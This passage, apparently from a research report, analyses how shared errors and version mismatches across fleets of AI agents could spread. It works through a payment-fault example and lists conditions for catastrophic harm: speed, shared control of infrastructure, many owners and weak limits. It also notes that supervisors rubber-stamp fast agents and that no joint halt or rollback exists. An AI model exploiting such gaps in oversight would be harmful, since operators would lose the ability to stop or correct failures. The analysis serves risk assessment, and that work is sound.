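Real models do not make errors independently, so variety protects less than this calculation suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The AI Village's agents came from different companies and still treated the same invented list as real.

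Operators can make the messages uniform and vary the models behind them, as Ethereum does with independently written programs that follow one set of rules. The common rules then become the shared weakness, because a mistake in the definition of "approved" would mislead every model that followed it correctly. The choice between uniform and varied models should probably depend on whether a failure can be undone. A uniform fleet is easier to test and repair, which suits failures that staff can reverse in an afternoon, but if a simultaneous failure would be permanent, it makes more sense to accept some version skew in exchange for variety.

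### What would make the harm catastrophic

Scaling up the payment fault would not by itself make it catastrophic. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same arrangement, and a common supplier changes the meaning of "approved" for all their senders while every payment agent keeps the old one. The agents would make 80,000 unapproved payments an hour. If people would have refused one in 20 of these, at $10,000 each, the bad payments would come to $40 million an hour. Knight lost money about 15 times faster. The total would reach about $6.7 billion only if all 1,000 companies missed the fault for a full week.

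For a version mismatch to do catastrophic harm, meaning harm on a scale that society could not readily absorb or reverse, several things would probably have to be true at once:

- **Speed.** The agents act faster than people can understand what is happening. Reid and colleagues add that the people meant to supervise many fast agents tend to approve requests by reflex.
- **Shared control of important systems.** The agents run something that many people depend on and that a refund cannot repair, such as a power grid or the supply of medicines.
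- **Many owners.** No single organisation can see the whole failure, identify the mismatched versions or order a rollback.
- **Weak limits.** No independent control blocks the harmful action or stops the system automatically.

Serious harm requires more than speed and shared control. In the "flash crash" of 2010, to which algorithmic trading contributed, US shares briefly lost roughly $1 trillion in value. The crash was not a case of version skew, so it only illustrates how quickly automated systems can affect one another.

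These conditions did not seem to occur together often in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in insurance, finance, online retail and other sectors and found that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Customer-facing agents usually had narrow tasks, often with only one agent active at a time, and passed on the full context when they handed over a case, which leaves relatively little room for misunderstanding.

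Some of the conditions for serious harm are getting closer to being met. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a service in Australia that lets an AI agent complete purchases for a cardholder, which involves the agent, the shop and two banks. Automated systems already bid in electricity markets on behalf of large batteries, though they don't use language models. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through infrastructure with several operators. No standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt or rollback, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it ordered one.
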